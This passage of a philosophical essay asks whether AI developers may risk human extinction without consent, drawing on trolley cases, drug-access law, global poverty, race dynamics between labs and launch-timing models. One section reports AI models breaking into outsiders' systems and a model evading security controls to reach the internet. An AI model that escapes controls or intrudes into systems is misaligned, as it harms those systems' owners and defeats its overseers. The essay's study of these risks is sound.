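Advocates for the sick have three good replies. One is that launching an AI is more like diverting a runaway trolley. Most people think a bystander may turn a trolley away from five people towards one, even though this kills the one. Ageing is likewise a danger already under way, and it threatens everybody. But the bystander only redirects an existing danger, while an AI company creates a new one. Thomson, who made the bystander case famous, later decided that he may not turn the trolley. She argued that hardly anyone in his place would turn it onto himself,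 so he may not turn it onto a stranger. AI executives escape this objection because they are risking their own lives too.

The second reply is that need does justify some risk, as it does for an ambulance on its way to a dying patient. This seems right, so the sick can reasonably ask everyone else to accept a somewhat larger risk for a cure than for a better video game. But no town would let its ambulances run a 1% chance of killing everyone who lives there. Need might help to justify the risk from AI if it is one in ten thousand, as LeCun believes, but it falls far short of justifying a 10% risk.

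The last reply is that a developer who chooses not to build a cure may merely be allowing deaths, but a government that forbids the cure is stopping someone else from helping. A gunman who keeps a surgeon away from the operating table until the patient dies has surely killed the patient. On this point Andreessen has a better case than the talk of omissions suggests, and supporters of a government-imposed pause shouldn't defend it by saying that it merely allows deaths.

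Still, it is sometimes right to stop a rescuer. If a man is driving to save five people from drowning and someone lies trapped in the road, a police officer who stops him from running that person over doesn't murder the five. A ban on a dangerous AI is like the officer's act if the danger is real, and like the gunman's if it isn't. So we can't judge the charge that a pause kills the sick without considering how likely the danger is.

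### Patients who wanted unapproved drugs

American judges have considered whether dying patients have a right to take drugs that have passed only the first, small round of safety tests. The Abigail Alliance, a group of terminally ill people and their supporters, wanted access to such drugs. Its founder's daughter, Abigail, had died of cancer after a long fight to get experimental drugs that the regulator later approved, according to The New York Times (2007).

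The Alliance's argument was similar to Bostrom's. It said that terminally ill people with no other treatment face a different balance of risk and benefit from other patients, so a wait that is prudent for others may be fatal for them. It claimed a constitutional right for people "in mortal peril" to try to save their own lives, even by illegal or very risky means, and compared this right to self-defence. It also appealed to the old legal rule against interfering with a rescue.

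In *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. Eschenbach* (2007), the full D.C. Circuit voted eight to two to reject the claim to a right of access to unproven drugs, after a smaller panel of the same court had accepted it. The Alliance argued that until 1962 American governments had let doctors and patients judge whether a drug worked. The majority answered that these drugs hadn't been proven safe either, and that American lawmakers had regulated dangerous medicines since 1736, when Virginia passed a law on excessive dispensing. It therefore found no deeply rooted tradition of access to unproven drugs, and the Supreme Court requires such a tradition before judges recognise a new right of this kind.

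The legal answer doesn't settle the moral question. In *Abigail Alliance, Fundamental Rights, and the Declaration of Independence*, a legal blogger at The Volokh Conspiracy agreed with the ruling as a matter of law but found it abhorrent that a government would deny dying people the means to try to save themselves. Congress later partly adopted that view. A 2018 federal law lets patients with life-threatening illnesses ask companies, without the regulator's permission, for drugs that have passed first-stage tests, though the companies may refuse.

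Even if the Alliance should have won, it does not follow that the sick may demand superintelligence. Abigail would have risked her own life, which was hers to risk. A patient who demands superintelligence in the hope of a cure is asking to endanger other people too, including healthy people and children who can't understand what she is asking for. The drugs had at least passed a safety trial on a few dozen volunteers. Nobody can run an equivalent trial for extinction risk, because a failed trial could kill people who never volunteered.

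Transplants from animals come closer to the AI case. In the 1990s surgeons hoped to use pig organs, but some researchers feared that a pig virus might infect a patient and spread to the public. In 1998 Fritz Bach, a transplant researcher at Harvard, and several colleagues called for a moratorium until the public had debated the risk. They saw that a patient can't consent to a risk on her neighbours' behalf. Scientists later bred pigs with edited genes to reduce the danger, and surgeons now transplant pig kidneys into living patients and watch them closely for infections. Patients waited decades, mostly because human bodies rejected the organs, and some died waiting. But few people would say that the researchers who urged caution murdered them.

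AI companies also put the sick at risk without asking them, and Andreessen speaks for the sick without having consulted them. Some sick people would surely accept a large risk for a cure. Others, as Bostrom notes, would prefer a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, and on a prioritarian view their wish should count for more because they are badly off. A dying man who thinks of his daughter's future may well be more cautious than a healthy investor. Nobody can say what the sick want without asking them, which the rights-based case also requires.

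### What rich countries owe the poor

The poor have a different complaint from the sick, because other people may have helped to cause their poverty, whereas nobody gave the woman her motor neurone disease. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), the philosopher Thomas Pogge accepts that harming people is worse than failing to help them, but argues that rich countries are harming the poor.

Pogge's main evidence is the international rules that rich countries largely wrote. Whoever seizes power in a country can legally sell its oil and borrow money in its name. This rewards coups, finances dictators and leaves the next government with the debts. Trade rules agreed in 1994 require most countries to grant 20-year patents on medicines, which can make new drugs too expensive for the poor. Pogge thinks governments could foresee these effects and avoid them by changing the rules, so the people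 who impose the rules share responsibility for the resulting deaths. He blamed poverty for about 18 million deaths a year, then a third of all deaths, and pointed out that clean water, better food, vaccines and antibiotics could prevent most of them. The number has fallen a good deal since.

The philosopher Mathias Risse objects that poverty has declined enormously under the present global order, so it is odd to say that the order harms the poor. Pogge answers that the right comparison is with a fairer set of rules that governments could have adopted. A slaveholder can't defend himself by pointing out that his slaves eat better than their grandparents did. This seems right, but the size of the harm then depends on how well the fairer rules would have worked, and economists disagree about that.

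If Pogge is right, the poor can demand progress as a matter of justice, not charity. But their claim is against the governments that shape the rules and, to some extent, the citizens who vote for them and the companies that profit. It isn't against a fisherman in Bangladesh or a nurse in Peru, whom a superintelligence would endanger as much as the citizens of rich countries. A debtor who owes a widow money may not raise it by betting her house and her neighbours' houses on a horse, even if the horse is a favourite. Similarly, an AI company may not settle what rich countries owe the poor by risking the lives of the poor.

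The sick and the poor also seem to have a claim to other things before faster AI progress. According to the World Health Organization, malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, mostly young children in Africa, although bed nets and drugs prevent many deaths. Tuberculosis kills more than a million, and doctors have been able to cure it since the 1950s. In the worst-affected countries, about one child in ten dies before the age of five, usually from something that a decent clinic could have prevented or treated. These children need care that rich people already have. In 2025 the United States shut down its foreign aid agency, which paid for a lot of this kind of care. Governments that cut such aid are badly placed to argue that they must race towards superintelligence for the sake of the poor.

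Inventions do eventually reach poor people. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that inventors keep only about 2% of the value of what they invent, and the rest goes to others. Mobile phones and vaccines have changed life in the poorest countries. But the benefits don't reach everyone at once. Effective combination treatment for HIV appeared in 1996 and cost more than $10,000 a year per patient. An Indian manufacturer first offered a version for $350 a year in 2001, and millions of Africans died before treatment reached them. Cheap, capable AI might spread faster, since software costs almost nothing to copy, but clinics, nurses and refrigerated lorries would be as scarce as before.

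Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* makes a more general contractualist case for putting the poorest first. Contractualists don't add up different people's claims, so they compare how much each person can expect to benefit. A bed net from the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) gives a very poor child a fair chance of a large benefit. A donation to prevent extinction changes each person's chance of survival by a tiny amount, so nobody has a strong claim to it. The paper concludes that a contractualist should fund the nets. It also holds that people who have suffered an injustice don't automatically come before strangers in greater need.

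This argument is about what to do with a donation, so it doesn't directly count against a pause on contractualist grounds. One donor makes hardly any difference to the risk of extinction, whereas a worldwide pause might remove most of it. If the risk is 10%, each person's claim to the pause is about as strong as the claim of a child in one of the worst-affected countries to protection from everything that might kill her before she is five. If it is 0.38%, the child's claim is far stronger. Governments can also meet both claims, because stopping the construction of a dangerous AI doesn't reduce the supply of bed nets.

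### Rights to health and to science

International law appears to give the sick and the poor a more specific claim. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognizes everyone's right to the highest attainable standard of health, and article 15 recognizes a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. China has ratified the treaty, but the United States, which signed it in 1977, never has.

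Neither right includes a right to have a particular technology built. A government must use the resources it has to improve people's health step by step, and it must not keep the results of science from those who need them. A tuberculosis patient therefore has a good complaint against a government that won't supply a cheap drug, while a patient hoping for a drug that no one has invented has a weaker one.

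In 2020 the UN committee that monitors the treaty also included the precautionary principle in the right to science. Its list of unacceptable harms includes threats to human life, irreversible effects, and dangers imposed without properly considering the rights of those affected. Extinction from AI would fit all three descriptions. But the committee warned that precaution shouldn't block beneficial science. A government that paused AI would therefore have a good defence if it made the pause no broader than the danger required and looked for other ways to deliver the lost benefits.

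### What a pause would owe

Nozick offers a principle for choosing those other ways. He imagines a man with epilepsy whose neighbours forbid him to drive because he might have a seizure and kill someone. The ban makes the neighbours safer, but it stops the man from getting to work, and he may never have hurt anybody. Nozick thinks the neighbours may forbid him to drive only if they make up for the disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis. In his view, they must do enough that the ban doesn't leave the man less able than other people to lead a normal life, but they needn't pay him enough to make him indifferent to it.

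Nozick limits this principle to important things that nearly everyone does and that some people do more dangerously than others, such as driving. He excludes playing Russian roulette on strangers and using an especially dangerous manufacturing process. Building superintelligence looks very much like using such a process, so a government that imposed a pause would owe AI companies nothing under his principle.

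The sick can describe their loss differently. Nearly everyone seeks treatment when ill, and a pause would close off one way of finding it. Nozick admitted that his principle depends heavily on how one classifies an action, as it does here. It seems to me that the patients have the stronger argument. They didn't build the dangerous machine, and they would lose years of life for everyone's safety. Unlike the epileptic driver, a person with an incurable disease is left no worse off than she already is. But the pause does leave her worse off than she would have been, by the decision of people who gain from it, and that is enough for a claim to some compensation.

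Money alone would do little for someone who is about to die. They need another route to treatment, the equivalent of the epileptic's taxi, and medical research is the obvious one. An extra 0.1% of the world's income, spent by governments on this research, would come to more than $100 billion a year, over twice the budget of the American National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of medical research. Rich countries should pay most of it, because they can afford to and because, if Pogge is right, they already owe it. One good use for some of the money is the Health Impact Fund proposed by Pogge and the economist Aidan Hollis. It would pay drug companies according to how much a medicine improves people's health, provided that they sold it at cost, so a company would earn as much by saving someone in Malawi as by saving someone in Switzerland.

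Governments could also exempt narrower medical AI from the pause. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, helped win its makers a Nobel Prize in 2024 without raising fears of an AI takeover. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published results from a small trial of a drug for a fatal lung disease, having used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. After 12 weeks, lung function had improved slightly in patients on the highest dose and declined slightly in those on a placebo. The trial had only 71 patients, so it is weak evidence that the drug works, but it shows that AI can contribute to medicine without being smarter than its users at everything.

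A limit based only on computing power would restrict some medical models. By outside estimates, the 2020 version of AlphaFold took only about a 300th of the computing that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows for one training run, but ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took slightly more than the whole allowance, according to its makers. Governments would have to grant exceptions, but every exception is a possible loophole, and a model that designs useful proteins may also help someone design a dangerous virus. An exemption for medicine should therefore come with inspections, and it can't cover a general-purpose system whose owner merely promises to use it on cancer.

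If narrower AI worked well, it would also reduce the number of deaths during a pause. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, without superintelligence, the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then mean five years at today's death rate and 45 at a tenth of it, which is like waiting nine and a half years now. He accepts that such a breakthrough could push the best launch date far into the future. DaystarEld, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, complains that Bostrom never estimates how likely the breakthrough is, even though he works out the pace of safety research in great detail. The complaint is fair, because for someone in her thirties the chance of effective anti-ageing treatment within 40 years could matter more than almost anything else in the calculation. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance, and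 a government that paused superintelligence and did nothing for medicine would reduce it.

Compensation of this kind would still fail some people. Superintelligence might find a cure in 2035 that ordinary research would not find until 2060, and people who die of the disease in between would lose decades of life for everyone else's safety. Nobody can compensate them after they die, so a government that takes this debt seriously has to start paying when the pause begins.

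## Does the constraint bind a developer who expects a rival to build it anyway?

Unlike a government, which can order every developer on its territory to stop, a company can stop only itself. Suppose the head of a careful laboratory agrees that nobody may expose humanity to a risk of extinction without permission. She can reply that if she shuts down, her rivals will build the same system a few months later, with less care. On her view, people will face the danger whatever she does, and she can reduce it by continuing to build.

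Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's founders had a related idea. They thought the company could make the total risk from AI lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. He says the plan is to show that responsible practices are possible and get competitors to copy them, not to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of these practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

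### A 15% risk or a 30% risk

In an online debate about Anthropic in 2025, one participant imagined an employee who puts the risk of doom at 15% if Anthropic builds human-level AI and at 30% if some other company does. If doom means extinction, Anthropic may seem to halve the risk.

The reduction in risk is smaller, because Anthropic might not build the AI first. If it has a one-in-three chance of doing so, its presence lowers the total risk from 30% to 25% (a third of 15% plus two-thirds of 30%). That is still 400 million fewer expected deaths. But another well-funded competitor also makes everyone hurry, and if this adds more than five percentage points to the risk, the world would be safer without the company.

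Another participant pointed out that rivals won't stop building once Anthropic has finished. Suppose Anthropic launches first, and then a rival launches a system that carries the full 30% risk. The chance of surviving both launches is 0.85 × 0.70, or about 60%, so the total risk is about 40%, compared with 30% if Anthropic had never existed. Anthropic's launch lowers the total risk only if it cuts the rival's later risk to less than about 18%. It might do this by influencing regulation or by using its own AI to defend against worse ones. The case for launching first therefore depends on what the company does with its lead as well as on how carefully it builds.

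*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models why fear of catastrophe might not slow such a race. In a simplified version, a company gains *W* by winning and loses *C* in a catastrophe, which has probability *d* whoever launches. If the company is sure its rival will launch, racing is worth *W* − *dC* and staying out is worth −*dC*. Racing is better by *W*, however large *C* is, because the company faces the same risk of catastrophe either way.

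The result depends on the company being sure that its rival will launch. Suppose staying out has a probability *q* of leading everyone to stop, and racing gives up that chance. Racing is then better only if *W* is greater than *qdC*. Since *C* includes the deaths of the executives and their children, even a small *q* could make staying out the better choice. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that if China isn't planning to build such a system rapidly, the United States has no urgent need to race for one. So anyone who invokes the race needs good evidence that the others are racing and would continue regardless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

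### Killing one person to prevent two killings

If the careful company really would lower the total risk, consequentialism would justify its joining the race. A constraint might still forbid it. Suppose two gunmen are each about to kill somebody, and both will go home if you kill an innocent third person. If you do, one person dies instead of two. Most people who believe in constraints think you may not, because your duty is to refrain from killing, not to minimize the total number of killings. Nozick called the view they reject a "utilitarianism of rights".

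The case with 15% and 30% risks has the same structure. With eight billion people at risk, a launch by the careful company kills 1.2 billion in expectation and prevents a launch that would kill 2.4 billion, so it saves two people for each one it kills. A threshold deontologist might allow the launch if the ratio were high enough, but if the required ratio is 100 to one, the careful company would have to cut its risk from 15% to 0.3%.

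Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, hears of a job researching chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, another chemist will take the job and pursue the research with more enthusiasm. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams thought this ignored each person's special responsibility for what he does himself, rather than what other people do.

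Another reason to distrust the excuse is that nearly everyone in the industry can use it. OpenAI's founders worried about Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and Musk started xAI after criticising both OpenAI and Google. Each new company could present itself as the careful one, and together they produced the race that each now cites as a reason to build. At most one of them can be the safest, and a person deciding whether to start a company is badly placed to judge whether hers will be.

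### What the people at risk would prefer

The innocent person in the gunmen case gains nothing from being killed, but the people at risk from AI are the same eight billion whichever company builds it. If joining the race lowers the total risk, it improves everyone's chances of survival. In that case, an ex ante contractualist would find it hard to object, and it is unclear that joining infringes a right against having one's prospects worsened.

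Whether the constraint binds depends on what we compare people's prospects with. A burglar who empties a house that another burglar would have emptied an hour later leaves the owner no worse off than she would otherwise have been, but he has still robbed her. If the second burglar excused the first, two companies could each endanger everyone, each point to the other, and wrong nobody. This is a good reason to compare people's prospects with what they would be if nobody built the system. But if building first really does make people safer than they would be if the rival built it, the developer is harder to condemn than the burglar, who does nothing for the owner.

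In the online debate, a critic of Anthropic argued that even if several killers are after a man called Bob, you may not try to murder him yourself, even in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed. Anthropic's defenders compared the company to a surgeon who does a dangerous operation on a dying patient. But a surgeon has to ask the patient first, and nobody has asked the eight billion people whom AI would put at risk.

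A third participant half-jokingly offered a stronger case for joining. You learn that three hitmen are coming for a friend, and you can save him only by hiring a fourth with terrible aim, who will shoot first and scare the others away. It seems fine to hire the fourth man, and your friend would probably thank you. The critics replied that in real life you would call the police, and that your judgment would be suspect if you stood to collect a fortune whenever your hitman missed. AI companies don't want anyone dead, but they too stand to make a fortune if all goes well.

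The friend prefers a bad shot to three good ones, but he would much rather have no hitmen at all. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin thinks that most people who understood the situation would focus on the threat that all the AI companies pose to their lives, not on which company was behind it. A preference for 15% over 30% is therefore good evidence that people would agree to the company joining, but only if nobody can get the risk close to zero. The defence is much weaker if everyone could stop.

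One of Anthropic's harshest critics in the debate allowed that a company might be in morally murky territory, rather than plainly doing evil, if it loudly announced that it was building a potential doomsday machine, told governments to shut down its whole industry, and lobbied hard for this. Another participant compared such an announcement to asking for consent. It would be a poor substitute, since most people would never hear it and couldn't shut anything down if they did, but it would make people more likely to find out about the risk and stop it.

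### Working in a laboratory

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. In an essay explaining the move, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and said that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He thinks that no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI don't currently justify the danger. In his view, the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence depend on the chance that someone else will build it anyway.

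Carlsmith accepts much of the rights-based case, so the justification for what his employer, Anthropic, does rests almost entirely on the race argument. He thinks the world is better off with Anthropic in it, mainly because a leading company can do useful safety research, publish evidence of danger and support regulation. But he isn't as sure as he would like to be, and he distrusts predictions that Anthropic will do these things when they would cripple its business. He doesn't think the company should shut down alone now, though he thinks a time may come when it should.

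Carlsmith also separates whether Anthropic does good from whether he should work there. Someone could do good in a company that does harm overall, like a mechanic who repairs the brakes on Häggström's taxi while the driver prepares to jump the bridge. This seems right for people who make the systems safer, provided their work doesn't also persuade the company to take the risk. Carlsmith recognises that danger, and says he wrote the essay partly to stop people from reading too much endorsement into his decision.

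The argument is harder to make for the engineers whose job is to make the models more capable. They can say that somebody else will take their place if they resign, but that is George's excuse. The philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made much difference. He argues that people who knowingly take part in a joint wrong are accountable for it, however small the difference each makes. If launching a dangerous AI wrongs everyone, the engineers who build it share in the wrong, though less than the executives who decide to launch it.

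Some critics go much further. One called for ostracising everyone in the industry, including safety researchers, whose work he considers public relations. Another preferred to call the work evil rather than the worker, because people stop listening when they are told they are evil. An alignment researcher at OpenAI replied that they worked there because they took the danger seriously, and that comparisons with Nazis wouldn't persuade anyone like them to talk to the critics.

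The second critic is probably right about both tactics and blame. An engineer who thinks the risk is one in ten thousand may be negligent if she has never looked into it, but she isn't in the same position as a colleague who believes the risk is 15% and carries on. Separately, a commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that someone who judges whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a great deal of money if it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest is real. He plans to accept Anthropic shares for now, partly so he can give money away, and to reconsider later.

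### How the companies have behaved

A company that stays in the race to make it safer should be willing to give up some speed for safety. Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit it to pausing training whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic was candid about the pressure it is under, and the change fits the race argument. But the change also weakens the reason to think Anthropic's risk is 15% when a rival's is 30%, because a company that matches its rivals' pace may also match their risk.

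Even so, the two leading companies each slowed down on their own later that year. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training in the summer, after its own models had broken into outsiders' systems. In September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got round security controls and reached the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said this put it at a competitive disadvantage. These pauses show that a company can stop for a while without a rival's agreement, but they lasted only weeks, so they don't show that it could stop for years and remain in business.

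The companies have also asked for help to slow down together. In July, Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier", the letter that asked the American government for tools to do this. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to the first, which gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. The other two are limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He added that pacing does not mean halting. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

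On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and would delay it further if its security and alignment work wasn't ready. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called the delay a precaution and said no security incident had prompted it. The company will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

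Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticizes the delay because outsiders never saw the original start date and can't check the new one, and Anthropic decides for itself when it is ready. Anthropic had also already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October stock market filing, and it released new models in September and November. These are fair points and a good argument for the outside evaluators. But the blog also mentions a larger sacrifice. According to Amodei, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a lead of several months.

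Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The claim that Anthropic lowers the total risk is also hard to check. Anthropic's example may make rivals more careful, but its success may also make them hurry, and nobody can observe a world without Anthropic to see which effect is larger. Amodei's record gives him a better claim than most of his rivals to being careful, but it doesn't show that he has lowered the total risk.

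### A duty to seek a joint halt

A developer who says "I have to do this because the others will" is pleading necessity, much as Kaufmyn did after blocking OpenAI's door. Kaufmyn had to show that she had no adequate legal alternative. It seems reasonable to ask the same of the developer, whose alternative is for everyone to stop together. If the developer hasn't tried to bring that about, or would refuse it if offered, the race isn't her real reason for building the system.

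Amodei only partly passes this test. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. A worldwide halt with reliable inspections would answer the worry about authoritarian states. The benefits would remain, but they don't replace permission, and many experts dispute his belief that AI can be safe, which is a claim about the size of the risk. He therefore seems to want a slower race even if everyone could stop. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible. That promise is surprising from someone who relies on the race to justify building AI, because his rivals would presumably carry on.

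Carlsmith's position is more consistent, since he supports a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence until developers understand much better how to build it safely. He told a reader that he hadn't signed the Statement on Superintelligence because he was unsure about its demand for strong public buy-in. He wanted to work out what kind of public support, beyond ordinary democratic decisions, an otherwise safe technology should need.

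Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes a plan that fits the duty well. The United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It should resume development only if that fails and China seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it can without losing. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowing down, far longer than the American lead over China. The plan puts the burden on whoever wants to resume. The companies, by contrast, have kept building while asking for coordination.

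Critics mock promises to stop only if everyone else does. Tech Trenches says Anthropic would never have to keep its first pledge to slow down, made in June, because some rival will always refuse. An account published by Fudan University gives the case for such conditions. A laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, so laboratories in several countries should pause together and let others verify it. Carlsmith adds that if rivals plan to charge ahead regardless, a company can't change their behaviour by following the rule it wishes they would follow. But a conditional promise can still be useful if the company names the rivals that would have to stop and says what inspections it would accept, because everyone could then see who was holding out.

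An agreement among competitors to slow down AI development could count as an illegal cartel, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, which also reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. So the duty can't require a private pact, but it can require a company to ask for a law that binds both itself and its rivals, and to support a good one when somebody proposes it.

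Anthropic's record on supporting AI regulation is mixed. In 2025, one of its executives complained that New York's bill on frontier AI could endanger smaller companies by imposing fines of millions of dollars for technical violations. The bill's author replied that it covered only companies spending more than $100 million on training a model. In November 2026, Amodei asked for much stricter rules, under which officials could block the training of a model whose safeguards don't match its abilities. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. His proposals would slow every American laboratory together, but they would not make them stop or require the public's permission.

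## How does the rights standard rank a pause against consequentialist standards?

Amodei wants to slow the laboratories down without stopping them, but governments could do much less than that, or much more. Five policies cover most of the range:

- *Unrestricted race*: companies launch a superintelligence as soon as they can build one.
- *Short pause*: companies build it, then spend about a year making it safer before they launch it.
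- *Halt*: nobody builds it until scientists agree that it is safe and the public accepts it, as the Statement on Superintelligence asks.
- *Enforced treaty*: a coalition of governments stops development everywhere, puts pressure on countries that refuse, and decides when to resume.
- *Permanent ban*: nobody ever builds it.

Comparing them requires numbers that nobody knows, so the ones here are only an example. Suppose a system launched today would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and would otherwise let people live another 1,400 years on average, as Bostrom assumes. The short pause halves the risk, because he expects safety work to go fastest in the first months after researchers have the finished system to study. They don't have it during the halt or the treaty, and the risk falls by a tenth of its remaining level each year. The halt lasts 20 years and the treaty 40. About 1% of the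 people now alive die each year, slightly more than today's 0.8% because they are getting older. Nuclear war, engineered plagues and all other dangers together have a 1 in 2,000 chance of ending humanity each year, until a superintelligence removes them.

| Policy | Launch | Risk of extinction at launch | Average remaining life of people now alive | Chance that humanity gets a very long future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
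| Unrestricted race | Now | 10% | 1,260 years | 90% |
| Short pause | After 1 year | 5% | 1,320 years | 95% |
| Halt | After 20 years | About 1% | 1,150 years | 98% |
| Enforced treaty | After 40 years | About 0.15% | 970 years | 98% |
| Permanent ban | Never | None | 40 years | Close to zero |

On a person-affecting view, the fourth column matters. An *impersonal* view also counts the value of possible future people, who could vastly outnumber everyone alive, so the last column matters most. The rankings in the next table assume, for threshold deontology, that a launch without consent must save 100 people for each one it kills.

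| Policy | Consent constraint | Threshold deontology | Person-affecting welfare | Prioritarian welfare | Impersonal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted race | Forbidden | Forbidden | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Short pause | Forbidden | Forbidden | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Halt | Allowed | Allowed | 3 | 3 | Joint 1 |
| Enforced treaty | Allowed, but not the launch that follows | Allowed, and so is the launch | 4 | 4 | Joint 1 |
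| Permanent ban | Allowed | Allowed | 5 | 5 | 5 |

### Why some of the rankings look odd

Under the consent constraint, a permanent ban is no worse than a halt, though everyone now alive would die under the ban, nearly all of them within a century. The constraint only separates permitted acts from forbidden ones, and a ban is permitted because it exposes nobody to a new danger. Still, someone who believes in consent has a reason to prefer the halt, because people can waive their own rights, and a permanent ban would keep superintelligence from them even if they all wanted it.

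A risk of about 1% remains when the pause ends, so the rights standard allows the launch only if a majority can consent for everyone. Häggström asks for a solid majority of the world's population because he thinks requiring unanimity would be "tantamount to a blanket prohibition".

The constraint forbids the treaty's launch because Scher and colleagues would let development resume once it is safe enough, without asking the public. In the example, this leaves a 0.15% risk of extinction, or 12 million expected deaths. A threshold deontologist would allow that launch, since it saves more than 600 people for each one it kills in expectation. The launch after the halt saves only about 80 for each expected death, so it needs the public's permission.

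The race passes the threshold deontologist's test if we count years of life instead of lives, because launching today gives the average person about 300 expected years of life for each one it takes away.

A person-affecting view ranks the race above the halt because about 18% of the people now alive would die during a 20-year halt, while the race has a 10% chance of killing everyone. But if the risk today is 50%, the halt ranks first, with an average remaining life of 1,090 years, compared with 1,040 for the short pause, 960 for the treaty and 700 for the race. If a successful launch added only 20 years to each life, the average remaining life under the short pause and the halt would be within about a year of each other, even with a 10% risk today.

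Prioritarians give extra weight to the old and the sick, who can't wait, yet they rank the policies in the same order. The extra weight puts the race further ahead of the halt, but the race would rank above the short pause only if the weighting were equivalent to multiplying the death rate by more than five. The weighting matters more when the risk today is 50%. The short pause then moves ahead of the halt if the weighting is equivalent to raising the death rate from 1% to about 1.3%.

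The last odd result is that an impersonal view, which treats extinction as worse than any other view does, ranks the permanent ban last. Without superintelligence, humanity in this example would last another 2,000 years on average before something else destroyed it. On that view, a 90% chance of surviving for millions of years with superintelligence is worth far more. If people could remove the other dangers without superintelligence, the ban would rank first or close to it.

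### The best time to launch, for people alive now

Bostrom works out how long people should wait if all they want is to live as long as possible. Let *m* be the share of people who die each year, *L* people's life expectancy after a successful launch, *p* the risk of extinction, and *k* the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. Suppose everyone waits one more year.

1. A fraction *m* of people die, and each of them loses a (1 − *p*) chance of *L* more years. The cost per person is *m*(1 − *p*)*L* years.
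2. The risk falls by about *kp*, which gains *kpL* years per person.
3. People also live through the year itself, which gains one year.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gains exceed the cost. The best moment to launch is when they are equal, so that 1 + *kpL* = *m*(1 − *p*)*L*. Solving for the risk gives

*p* = (*m* − 1/*L*) / (*k* + *m*).

Suppose *m* is 1/40, *L* is 1,400 and *k* is 0.1. Life expectancy is then highest if people launch when the risk is about 19%. A 50% risk would take about nine and a half years to fall that far.

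In Bostrom's tables, safety progress of 10% a year removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so *k* is about 0.105. The optimal risk at launch is then 18.6% and the optimal wait is 9.4 years, exactly as he reports.

Launching AI at a 19% risk of extinction means about 1.5 billion expected deaths. The rights constraint forbids the launch without consent, even though no other launch date would give people a longer life on average.

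In this simplified formula, Bostrom sets the annual death rate at 1/40 because the average person has about 40 years left. But people mostly die late in life, so far fewer than one in 40 die in any one year. A rate of 1/40 would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number, so the formula greatly exaggerates the harm of a short delay.

With the actual death rate of about 0.8% a year, the best risk at launch is between 6% and 7%. That figure is right only for delays of a few years, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. If the rate reaches 1% by launch, the best risk is about 8%, and getting there from 50% takes about 18 years instead of nine and a half. The difference is even larger if the risk starts at 20%, where the wait is about ten years instead of the eight months in Bostrom's table. A person-affecting view therefore supports a long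 halt much more strongly than his paper suggests. The constraint would still forbid launching at 6% without consent, since this would mean around 500 million expected deaths.

Other changes to the model matter less in the case that starts at 50%. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the wait grows from 9.4 years to 11.3, and the risk at launch is about 15%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait shrinks to 6.7 years and the risk is about 25%. If each extra year is worth a little less than the one before, the wait is 8.4 years and the risk is about 21%.

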